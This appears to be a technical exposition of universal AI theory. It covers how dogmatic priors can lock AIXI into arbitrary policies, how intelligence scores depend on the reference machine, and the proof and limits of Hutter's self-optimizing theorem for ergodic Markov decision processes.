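The other construction is more damaging and does not need a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior* because it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy to avoid the expected consequences of deviating. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, such as always pulling the middle lever, let $\xi$ be the standard universal mixture, and choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$, say 0.01.

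1. Build an environment $\nu$ that copies the mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. It returns each percept with the same probability as $\xi$. From the first deviation on, it pays 0 forever. A program can check for deviations because $\pi$ is computable, and $\xi$ itself belongs to Hutter's class, so $\nu$ does too.
2. Form a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. As shares of the total, $\nu$ has $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%, and $\xi$ has the remaining 1%. Every environment keeps some weight through $\xi$, so the new prior is universal.
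3. Let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the observed percepts the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares exactly where they were. However long the agent obeys, it remains 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell.
4. Compare the agent's options at the next step.

| Next action | Value in $\nu$ (share 0.9901) | Value in $\xi$ (share 0.0099) | Value in $\xi'$ |
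|---|---|---|---|
| Obey $\pi$, now and later | $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ | $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ | $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

As long as $\pi$'s value under the original mixture exceeds 0.01, obeying $\pi$ is worth more than 0.01 and deviating is worth less, so the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only Bayes-optimal one. AIXI can deviate only when it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$.

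The agent with two levers is in the same position when it stays with a reward of 1/2 because it assigns 90% probability to a trap. Under the dogmatic prior, an agent treats every deviation from a policy as a likely trap, even though the mixture still contains all the environments. The prior also supplies the kind of environment that the middle lever needed for protection, since following the policy never produces evidence against $\nu$.

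By Leike and Hutter's bound, the rigged machine can simulate the original one with only $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 7 bits, so an environment's weight falls by at most a factor of $2^7 = 128$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 20 bits are enough.

Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, well above the threshold, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. A dogmatic prior can likewise keep AIXI on any arm of a slot machine, or in any loop of a maze, that gives a positive average reward. Leike and Hutter add that dogmatic priors can constrain Bayesian reinforcement learners in general this way, with exceptions for classes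 of environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes and looks far enough ahead.

AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter attribute this to such an agent being too "hedonistic" for the threat of hell to work. In terms of the table, obeying is worth almost nothing whenever $\pi$ is about to guess wrong and the mixture has learned the sequence well enough to predict the error. The agent then deviates from $\pi$, and a single reward for a correct guess proves that it is not in hell.

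*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable universal prior under which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour. AIXI explores too little to be optimal in every computable environment under any universal prior, so choosing a different one does not fully solve the problem.

### What happens to the intelligence score

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform almost exactly like any chosen computable policy $\pi$, in every environment at once. The proof fixes a number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.01, this is again 459 steps. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and the original mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, because it always assigns positive probability to rewards of 1 starting next. Setting $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these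 values forces AIXI to follow $\pi$ for all 459 steps. Its later actions can change its value by at most 0.01.

The threshold now has to be low enough for the worst history, so 7 bits may no longer be enough. The mixture always contains an environment that replays the history so far and then gives reward 1 forever, and the weight of that environment puts a lower bound on the value of $\pi$. If there are only two possible percepts, the number of bits needed is therefore at most about one per step plus a modest overhead, or several hundred for 459 steps. This distorts the prior more than the 7-bit example does, but the definition of a universal prior still permits it.

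If the agent's lifetime is finite, the result covers even incomputable policies, because a finite table can list everything a deterministic policy would do in that time. For each such policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI must follow it.

For any given intelligence measure $\Upsilon_\xi$, an AIXI can therefore score very close to the minimum. Some computable policy scores that low, and a prior that is dogmatic about that policy produces an AIXI that does too. This AIXI is still balanced Pareto optimal and the most intelligent agent when measured with its own prior.

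An even easier way to make AIXI score badly is to keep it fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is 0, and the new measure puts 99% of its weight on the HeavenHell environment that punishes action 0 and shares the remaining 1% among all environments as before. The score then depends almost entirely on the first action. AIXI gets at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with another action gets at least 0.99, even if it never learns anything.

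Any computable policy $\pi$ can score nearly as high as AIXI, which has the maximum score, if the measure is built from a prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$. Leike and Hutter's example is the policy of doing nothing. A near-maximal score need not be high in absolute terms. In the table above, obeying $\pi$ has the same value under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$, so the change of prior only reduces the reward that other policies would get by deviating from $\pi$.

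### Why prediction is different

Rigged machines do much less harm to Solomonoff's predictor, because the complexity of a computable sequence limits the number of errors the predictor makes on it. If another machine needs 7 more bits to describe the sequence, the limit rises by a small multiple of 7, however long the sequence is.

The difference is that a predictor's guesses don't affect the evidence it receives, while AIXI's actions do. Suppose someone rigs the predictor's prior by putting 99% on a sequence of all zeros, and the true sequence begins with a one. The predictor probably gets the first symbol wrong, but that symbol rules out the false hypothesis whatever the predictor guessed. A dogmatic AIXI also holds a false hypothesis with 99% confidence, but only the result of disobeying could refute it, and the hypothesis gives AIXI a reason to obey. The prior can therefore reduce AIXI's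 reward at every step without AIXI ever seeing the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. Such a theorem would bound the loss from switching machines in terms of the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other, but with the dogmatic prior, 7 bits can be enough to cause a permanent loss.

A bad machine can still harm prediction over a short period, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge when they discuss the indifference prior. If the shortest program on a machine is more than $m$ bits long, the usual limit on errors is also more than $m$, so it guarantees nothing about the first $m$ predictions. The constant in an invariance theorem can be very large, but it adds to a predictor's error limit only once.

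### Are the bad machines just unnatural?

One could object that nobody would build AIXI on such a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. One has the agent's lifetime built into it, and the other has a complete policy and a threat built in.

Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter which of two agents scores higher. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by restricting its number of states and symbols, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness had to choose a machine because they wanted to run the test on real programs. They noted that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments with short descriptions in terms of lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules.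 They chose a minimal language with eight symbols because it was simple and made it easy to sample programs, and they added an instruction for random numbers.

They also thought that AIXI would score highly on any machine if agents could train on sample environments before the test, and they credited Hibbard with showing in 2009 that the choice of machine can cause serious problems for more limited agents. Training would help against the rigged HeavenHell measure, since an AIXI that had met this environment in training would know which first action to avoid. It would help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior much less. Such an agent follows its policy during training too, as long as the policy yields enough reward, so it never sees what other actions would bring unless someone forces it to deviate.

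Müller tried to define precisely what makes a machine natural. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one if we put a single 1 in front of the input, but it takes all million bits of the random string to make the ordinary machine imitate the rigged one. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. Müller therefore considered a random walk over all universal machines, in which random input bits determine which machine the current one will imitate next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, without anyone having to choose a reference machine.

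Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists. There is an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never come back. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Müller proved that no choice is uniquely natural, because relabelling all the outputs of the machines in a suitable set by a computable rule gives another set that works as well.

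He thinks that every other attempt will fail because of this relabelling problem too. For instance, a string describing the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and no fact about the gas makes either order the right one. He argues for this general claim but does not prove it. The argument carries over easily to agents. Swapping the names of the two actions turns one HeavenHell environment into the other, so a preference between them reflects a choice of names.

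Another idea is to accept a new machine only if it and a trusted reference machine can each simulate the other with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement would not exclude every dogmatic machine. Simulating the original machine on the dogmatic one takes 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the original one takes a program that describes the original machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$, plus a constant overhead. If $\pi$ is complicated, this program is long and the requirement excludes the machine. But the policy of repeating one action forever takes very few bits to describe, so the requirement may well accept the machine that enforces it.

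The appeal to natural machines does limit how far Leike and Hutter's results apply. Leike and Hutter prove that some universal priors, designed for the purpose, ruin AIXI, but not that AIXI would become dogmatic on an ordinary, simple machine. Anyone stating a guarantee for AIXI still has to say which priors it covers, and "the natural ones" has no accepted definition. The reference machine is one of the few parameters of an agent that Wyeth and Hutter call "nearly parameter-free", and it can determine almost everything the agent does.

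Genewein and colleagues take a position in between. They describe the universal prior as well motivated and not arbitrary, but concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the prior depend on the data instead of the machine, so the guarantee would be relative to the choice of data.

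### Is it a problem that optimality depends on the prior?

A Bayesian may find none of this alarming. On this view, a rational agent does what is best by its own beliefs, so an AIXI that is 99% sure disobedience leads to hell is right to obey. Nobody should expect its actions to look good under very different beliefs.

Legg and Hutter give an example that fits this view. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for each "yes". By the 13th round, an intelligent player will have settled on "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. But this verdict depends on a prior. A player who began with a strong suspicion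 about the 13th round would be just as consistent in saying "no", and the first twelve notes would provide no evidence against that suspicion.

This is a sound defence of Bayesian agents. The dogmatic AIXI makes no error of reasoning, and it is balanced Pareto optimal. But Hutter meant his agent to need no particular knowledge of its environment, and the universal prior to give it a neutral starting point. If one universal prior leads to learning and another to doing nothing, we can predict very little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal for *some* universal prior.

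The point came up in a discussion under the blog post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, whose author had written a paper with Hutter on the dangers of exploration. A reader asked why not simply aim for Bayesian optimality. The author answered that little can be said about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, since it "all depends on its prior", and that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The "almost" is needed for an agent with an infinite lifetime, because the dogmatic prior enforces only computable policies, and only while their expected future reward is not too low.

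Leike and Hutter therefore regard AIXI as a *relative* theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of universal machine. Such a theory can still be useful to anyone who accepts a particular prior, because AIXI is the best policy by that prior and there is an exact limit on what a rival could gain. But it provides no way to settle disagreements about the prior. Suppose one person puts 99% on the HeavenHell environment that rewards action 0 and another puts 99% on its mirror image. Each person's AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible on that person's measure and scores below 0.01 on the other's.

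## The self-optimizing theorem: if any policy can learn the class, the Bayesian one does

In 2002 Hutter proved a guarantee about how well an agent does in the true environment, which balanced Pareto optimality does not provide. If some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class learns to do so too. Hutter called this property *self-optimizing*. The result holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so in such a class a bad prior can slow the agent down but cannot stop it from eventually learning to act optimally.

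Hutter took the term from a 1986 textbook by Kumar and Varaiya on adaptive control, the engineering of controllers for systems whose parameters are unknown. *Self-Tuning Trackers* (Kumar and Praly, 1987) calls a controller self-optimal if its average cost over time is as low as possible, and self-tuning if its control rule converges to the optimal rule. The paper also proves that a controller can learn to hold a system's output near a fixed level without learning all the system's parameters. Hutter's property likewise requires the agent to earn as much as one that knows the true environment, but not to find out which environment that is.

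### Two versions of the theorem

The first version is for agents that live for $m$ steps and count all rewards equally. Let $R^{\pi}_{\nu}(m)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ over those steps, and $R^{*}_{\nu}(m)$ the highest total that any policy can expect. Take one policy $\tilde\pi_m$ for each lifetime $m$. These policies are self-optimizing if the average reward they miss goes to zero in every environment of the class:

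$$\frac{1}{m}\left(R^{*}_{\nu}(m) - R^{\tilde\pi_m}_{\nu}(m)\right) \to 0 \quad\text{as } m\to\infty, \text{ for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Hutter proved that if such policies exist, the Bayes-optimal policies for the same lifetimes are self-optimizing as well.

The theorem is about a sequence of agents, one for each lifetime $m$. The Bayes-optimal policy for a lifetime of 10 steps may never try an unfamiliar lever, while the one for 10,000 steps tries it early because it has longer to benefit from what it finds. Each policy stops at its own $m$, so none of them has any long-run behaviour. Hutter called this the "unattractive point" of the theorem. Using a single agent that keeps extending its planning horizon does not solve the problem. Hutter warns that an agent that plans up to step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$, for instance, can perform very poorly.

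The second version uses discounted value and does concern a single agent. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty, \text{ with probability 1, for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Then the same gap for the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ goes to zero with probability 1 in the true environment $\mu$.

The theorem still assumes a sequence of policies, but $\pi_t$ now only has to do well from step $t$ onwards. The plans of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ may contradict each other, and it may be impossible to combine them into one agent that does well. The Bayes-optimal policy is one deterministic rule for all times. Hutter considered the result powerful because an inconsistent sequence of policies is enough to prove that a consistent policy succeeds.

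The two versions give different answers for the HeavenHell pair, in which the first action decides all later rewards. No policy has an average reward near 1 in both environments, so the pair has no self-optimizing policies under the first version. The second, discounted version counts only future rewards, so it does not penalize mistakes that the agent can no longer correct. From step 2 onwards, all policies have the same value, so the gap is zero and every policy is self-optimizing.

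### The proof

The proof of the discounted version compares $\pi_\xi$ with the assumed good policy $\pi_t$ after the same history $h_{<t}$. It has three steps.

**1. Bound the gap.** With all values taken at $h_{<t}$,

$$w_\mu(h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\right).$$

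The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value in the mixture, which by linearity is the weighted sum of its values. Dividing by the weight of $\mu$ gives

$$V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu(h_{<t})}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\right).$$

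Suppose two environments have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the good policy falls short by 0.01 in the first and 0.03 in the second. Its weighted shortfall is 0.012, and the Bayes-optimal policy's can be no larger. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore falls short by at most about 0.013 in the first environment, but could fall short by as much as 0.12 in the second. It may do worse than the good policy in an environment with a low weight.

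**2. The sum goes to zero.** Each gap of the good policies goes to zero by assumption, so the sum does too if the class is finite. In an infinite class, some gaps may shrink more slowly than others, so at any time there may be environments in which $\pi_t$ still does badly. But a finite number of environments carry all but 1% of the weight, and the rest add at most 0.01 to the sum because no gap exceeds 1. The finite part eventually falls below 0.01 too, so the sum falls below 0.02. The same argument works for any other percentage. The posterior weights change over time, but they converge, so a finite set still suffices in the long run.

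**3. The weight of the true environment does not go to zero.** If it did, the bound could be useless even though the sum vanishes. In the earlier example, a lever pays with probability 0.9 in the true environment and 0.3 in the other, and each environment starts with weight 1/2. The inverse of the true environment's weight is therefore 2 at the start. A payout raises the weight to 0.75, so the inverse falls to 1.33. A failure lowers the weight to 0.125, so the inverse rises to 8. Under the true probabilities, the average inverse after one pull is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, which equals its starting value.

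Under Bayes' rule, when $\mu$ generates the percepts, $1/w_\mu(h_{<t})$ never rises on average from one step to the next, whichever actions the agent takes. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays a fair or unfavourable game and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 100, and no chance of becoming infinitely rich. A process that never rises on average is called a *supermartingale*, and a theorem of Joseph Doob implies that a nonnegative one converges to a finite number with probability 1. So the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, and the bound from step 1 goes to zero.

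The first version of the theorem needs only steps 1 and 2 because it compares policies at the start of the agent's life, when the weights still equal the prior.

The theorem does not require the weight of $\mu$ to approach 1. If the agent cannot tell two environments apart, their weights may stop changing, but the theorem still applies as long as a single policy does well in both.

The only fact the proof uses about the Bayes-optimal policy is that no $\pi_t$ has a higher value in the mixture. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues used this in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* to extend the theorem to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI is not defined as maximising value in the mixture, so they had to assume that its model of its own behaviour eventually does about as well there as the good policies. They had not yet found an interesting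 class of environments in which all the assumptions hold.

### What a small prior weight costs

The first version also gives an explicit bound. If the good policies miss at most $\Delta(m)$ of total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy misses at most $\Delta(m)/w_\mu$ in the true environment. If the prior weight $w_\mu$ is one in a million, this bound is a million times larger than $\Delta(m)$.

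Hutter derived an average loss of order $m^{-1/3}$ for finite classes of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. Suppose that the good policies lose exactly $m^{-1/3}$ per step on average.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Bound on average loss for $m = 10^6$ | Lifetime at which the bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.02 | $8\times10^{6}$ |
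| 1/1,000 | 10 | $10^{15}$ |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10,000 | $10^{24}$ |

The good policies themselves reach 0.01 with a lifetime of a million steps. Rewards are at most 1, so a bound of 10 or 10,000 rules nothing out. With a weight of one in a million, the bound is informative only for lifetimes above $10^{18}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, $10^{24}$ steps take about 32 million years.

Under the standard universal prior, an environment of only 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Each further bit doubles the bound and, at this rate of learning, makes the required lifetime eight times longer. The theorem's conclusion holds for any positive prior, but the prior determines how long the agent must run before the guarantee is informative.

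The discounted version adds a further factor because the posterior weight of the true environment can fall below its prior weight. By the gambler's argument, the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of the prior weight is at most 1%. So if the prior weight is one in a million, the good policies' weighted loss is multiplied by at most 100 million, with probability at least 99%. Hutter states a bound of this form for finite classes. The bound is often far too loose, since the factor approaches 1 if the posterior weight of the true environment approaches 1.

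Some dependence on the number of candidates is unavoidable, however. In *The sample-complexity of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag constructed an agent for any finite class of $N$ environments that, with high probability, is nearly optimal in all but at most a constant times $N\log^2 N$ steps. They also proved a matching lower bound. If all $N$ environments have equal weight, $1/w_\mu$ is $N$. Their bound limits the number of bad steps, while the bound involving $1/w_\mu$ limits the size of a loss, but both reflect how hard it is to find one environment among many. The agent with 65,536 actions, only one of which gives a reward, faces the same difficulty.

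### Whose history?

The discounted version has caused a lot of confusion, because its values depend on the history $h_{<t}$ and its statement does not make clear which policy generates that history. Even if some policy learns to act optimally in every environment by its own exploration, the Bayes-optimal policy may not. A reader might wrongly conclude from the theorem that it must, by assuming that each good policy generates its own history, as in the first version, where every policy acts from the first time step.

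This counterexample has no traps. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in a *generous* environment and 0 in a *stingy* one. Discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$. An explore-then-exploit agent pulls the right lever once, if nobody has pulled it yet, and then stays with the better lever. On its own history, it acts optimally in both environments from step 2 onwards.

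If the generous environment has a prior weight of 0.05, trying the right lever is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775 to the Bayes-optimal agent, where 0.45 is the value of one reward of 0 followed by 0.5 forever. Staying with the left lever is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. Nothing it then observes changes that choice, so in the generous environment it misses half the available reward at every step, even though the explorer succeeds on its own history.

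The table gives the gap to the best possible value for each policy when it takes over after either kind of history.

| History so far | Policy from now on | Gap, generous | Gap, stingy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lever tried | Explore-then-exploit | 0 | 0 |
| Right lever tried | Bayes-optimal | 0 | 0 |
| Left lever only | Explore-then-exploit | 0 | 0.05 |
| Left lever only | Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0 |

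The theorem is correct for both histories. Once someone has tried the right lever, neither the good policy nor the Bayes-optimal one has a gap. On the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, the explorer still has to run its experiment, which loses 0.05 in the stingy environment however late it takes over. No other policy avoids this problem, because after pulls of the left lever alone, any policy's two gaps add up to at least 0.05 and so cannot both go to zero. The theorem's assumption therefore fails on this history, and its conclusion does not follow.

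Catt and colleagues state the condition explicitly. A policy $\pi$ generates a history by acting in the true environment $\mu$, and the good policies $\pi_t$ must approach the best possible value in *every* environment $\nu$ of the class along this history. The theorem then implies that $\pi_\xi$ approaches the best possible value in $\mu$ along the same history. To conclude that the Bayes-optimal agent learns from its own experience, one has to take $\pi = \pi_\xi$ and check the condition on the histories that this agent produces.

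Hutter's condition is slightly weaker, since it requires $\pi_t$ to do well in $\nu$ only on histories that $\nu$ would typically produce. This is still enough, because if the actual history is not typical of $\nu$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ goes to zero, and so does its term in the sum, however badly $\pi_t$ does in $\nu$.

In the 2002 paper, Hutter does warn that the conclusion is valid for a given sequence of actions if the condition holds for that same sequence. He adds that the Bayes-optimal agent's actions are hard to characterise, so in practice the condition usually has to be proved for all possible actions. His 2005 book was less clear about how the histories arise. In 2013, Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning* restated the theorem with explicit histories, but in a less general form. The version that Catt and colleagues use is both explicit and general, but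 they introduce it by saying that AIXI can achieve strong asymptotic optimality if some policy or sequence of policies can. Since strong asymptotic optimality concerns a policy's own history, that summary can lead readers to the mistaken reading.

Growing horizons can make the condition hold. With weights $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$ in the same example, one experiment at step $t$ lowers the value by only about $1/(2t)$, so the explorer's gap goes to zero in both environments even after a long run of left pulls. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent cannot ignore the right lever forever in the generous environment. It first pulls that lever at step 37, with the prior weight on the generous environment still only 0.05.

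Control theorists had met a similar problem. Campi and Kumar (1996) describe it as well known for *certainty-equivalent* controllers, which act as if their current best estimate of the system were correct. Such a controller can settle on a wrong estimate, which keeps its long-term average cost above the minimum. Its actions determine the data it learns from, so it may never collect data that reveal the error.

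Kim and Lee build the distinction into their definition, which depends on both a class of environments and a *historic policy* that generates the data. A policy is self-optimizing for the two if its value along that data approaches the optimum in every environment of the class. Their agent, AIQI, can lack this property even where other policies have it. AIQI has no model of the environment and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. If the historic policy always wastes a good opportunity, AIQI learns that the action leading to it brings little reward, and so avoids that action. A Bayes-optimal agent learns from the same data how the environment works and can plan to use the opportunity. On its own history, however, AIQI comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour if its parameters are suitable, while AIXI may fail to do so on its own history.

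*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent that is a counterexample to the mistaken reading in AIXI's own setting. With a bounded horizon, the agent's value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, on its own history. If that were enough for the theorem to apply, AIXI's value would do the same, which contradicts Orseau's result. Orseau's result also implies that the theorem's condition cannot hold on AIXI's own histories in all computable environments. *Quantum AIXI* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* nevertheless list self-optimization among AIXI's properties without mentioning any condition on the class.

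## Where the self-optimizing theorem applies, and why not to all computable environments

The self-optimizing theorem is useful only for classes of environments that some policy can learn. The main example, which Hutter gave in the same 2002 paper, is the class of finite-state processes in which no mistake is permanent.

These are the *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The *state* is the latest observation, the only part of the past that affects what comes next. A delivery robot's environment is ergodic if the robot can always get from any room of the building to any other, but not if it can fall down a stairwell and get stuck there. HeavenHell is not ergodic either, because no policy gets out of heaven or hell.

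This definition is weak. Many authors require every policy to visit all the states, which would exclude an environment where a robot can stay in one room forever. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the usual definition too restrictive and proposes a milder one, but even that requires a unique optimal policy, which Hutter's definition does not.

### A policy that learns every ergodic process

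To apply his theorem, Hutter needed, for each lifetime of $m$ steps, a policy whose average loss goes to zero in every ergodic process as $m$ grows. A very simple policy is enough.

1. Act at random for the first $k_0$ steps.
2. Estimate each transition probability by how often the transition occurred.
3. For the rest of the lifetime, follow the best plan for the estimated process.

Random actions work because, in a process with $n$ states, a route of at most $n-1$ transitions leads from any state to any other. At each step, a random agent picks the right one of its $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions with probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, and the right transition then follows with probability at least $p$, the smallest nonzero transition probability. The agent therefore completes the route with probability at least $(p/|\mathcal{A}|)^{n-1}$. This bound may be tiny, but it is constant over time, so the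 number of visits to each state grows in proportion to $k_0$. The errors in the estimates then shrink like $1/\sqrt{k_0}$, and so does the reward that the agent loses by planning with them.

More exploration gives a better plan but leaves less time to use it. The random phase lowers the average reward per step over the lifetime by at most $k_0/m$. For a lifetime of a million steps, the two losses are as follows, up to a constant that depends on the environment.

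| Random steps | Average loss from exploring | Average loss from estimation errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The best balance is at $k_0 = m^{2/3}$, here ten thousand steps, where both losses are of order $m^{-1/3}$, or 0.01.

The constant can be enormous. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a display that shows how many correct presses the agent has made in a row. After 30 correct presses, the machine gives a reward of 1 for every further correct press, and any wrong press resets the count. The process is ergodic, but an agent pressing at random takes about two billion steps on average to reach 30. If an agent with a lifetime of a million steps spends ten thousand of them exploring at random, it reaches 30 with a probability of about one in 200,000, so it almost certainly learns nothing about the reward. An agent that used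 the display to work out one button at a time would know the whole sequence after at most 495 presses.

Hutter did not try to make the policy efficient, since he needed it only to show that the class is learnable. The Bayes-optimal agent does not have to explore at random and may do far better than the bound. For a finite class, the rate $m^{-1/3}$ also applies to this agent, with the further factor for the prior weight of the true environment. For an infinite class, the constants may be unbounded, and then the theorem still gives convergence but no common rate.

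The published proof is only a sketch. Its least obvious step is that a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small loss in the value of the resulting plan. Legg and Hutter returned to the theorem in *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (2004), and Legg works out this step in his thesis. If no estimated probability is off by more than a small $\varepsilon$, the plan's average loss over $m$ steps is at most of order $\varepsilon + 1/m$.

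### Why the effective horizon has to grow

In the discounted version of the theorem, the good policy $\pi_t$ must do well from step $t$ onwards after whatever history the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. That agent may have explored very little, so Hutter lets $\pi_t$ ignore the history. It acts at random for $\Delta$ steps, estimates the process from those steps alone, and then follows the best plan. This wastes all the earlier data, but it makes the policy work equally well after any history.

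An agent that starts again from scratch at step $t$ may lose all its reward for $\Delta$ steps. Its estimates become accurate only if $\Delta$ grows without limit as $t$ does, so for the loss to vanish, these steps must carry a share of the remaining discounted weight that shrinks to zero. Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ approaches 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without bound. The weights $1/k^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric weights do not because their ratio is always $\gamma$.

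The table gives the share of the remaining weight that 1,000 steps of exploration use up.

| Exploration starts at step | Weights $1/k^2$ | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Under geometric discounting, the cost of starting again never falls.

The condition does more than simplify the proof. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that with a bounded horizon, a Bayesian agent can stay locked into a bad policy even if it considers only ergodic processes. A dogmatic prior locks the agent in by making it expect an eternal hell if it deviates. Ergodic processes contain no such hell, but a punishment that outlasts the agent's horizon has the same effect.

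Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.3. In one environment, the right lever always gives 1. In the other, it sends the agent into a corridor, where it gets nothing for 459 steps before returning to the levers. Both environments are ergodic. Let the prior put 99% of its weight on the environment with the corridor, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99, so that rewards after the first 459 steps count for only 1% of the discounted total. Trying the right lever is then worth about 0.013, compared with 0.3 for staying with the left one. The agent therefore never tries the right lever, and if there is no corridor, it gets less than a third of the available reward forever.

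With weights $1/k^2$ and the same prior, the agent first pulls the right lever at about step 38,000. By then, the risk of 459 steps without reward is small compared with a 1% chance of more than tripling its reward for the rest of its life.

### Why AIXI does not inherit the guarantee

Hutter combined the two theorems to conclude that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing for any finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the horizon grows in the discounted case. For example, the class could contain every ergodic process with rational transition probabilities, and these can approximate any ergodic process arbitrarily closely. He described the policy as the first purely Bayesian one with this property that does not need a lifetime chosen in advance.

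This result covers an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes, so the agent is certain from the start that it can undo any mistake. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including those with traps. The theorem therefore does not cover AIXI, even in an ergodic environment, because the guarantee depends on the environments in the agent's mixture as well as the one it is actually in.

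The proof fails for AIXI because it bounds the agent's loss by a weighted sum of the good policies' losses over *all* environments in the class. A policy that explores at random loses little in the long run in an ergodic process, but it may lose almost everything in an environment that has looked ergodic so far but contains a trap. AIXI cannot rule out such an environment without trying the action that might trigger the trap, so the environment may keep its weight, and the bound need not go to zero.

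AIXI can fail even in an ergodic world. A slot machine is ergodic, yet a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a bad arm forever, as long as that arm gives some reward. Patience helped in the corridor, but it does not help here because the punishment AIXI imagines for switching arms never ends. AIXI might do better on an ordinary reference machine, but Hutter's theorem does not settle whether it does.

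Using the restricted agent instead would give a better guarantee, but only if the world is ergodic. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list "non-ergodic" among the features that make the real world "nasty". *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* gives the example of several agents learning side by side, where the same policy may bring different rewards later because the other agents have changed. An agent that is certain it can recover from anything will also experiment with things it should leave alone.

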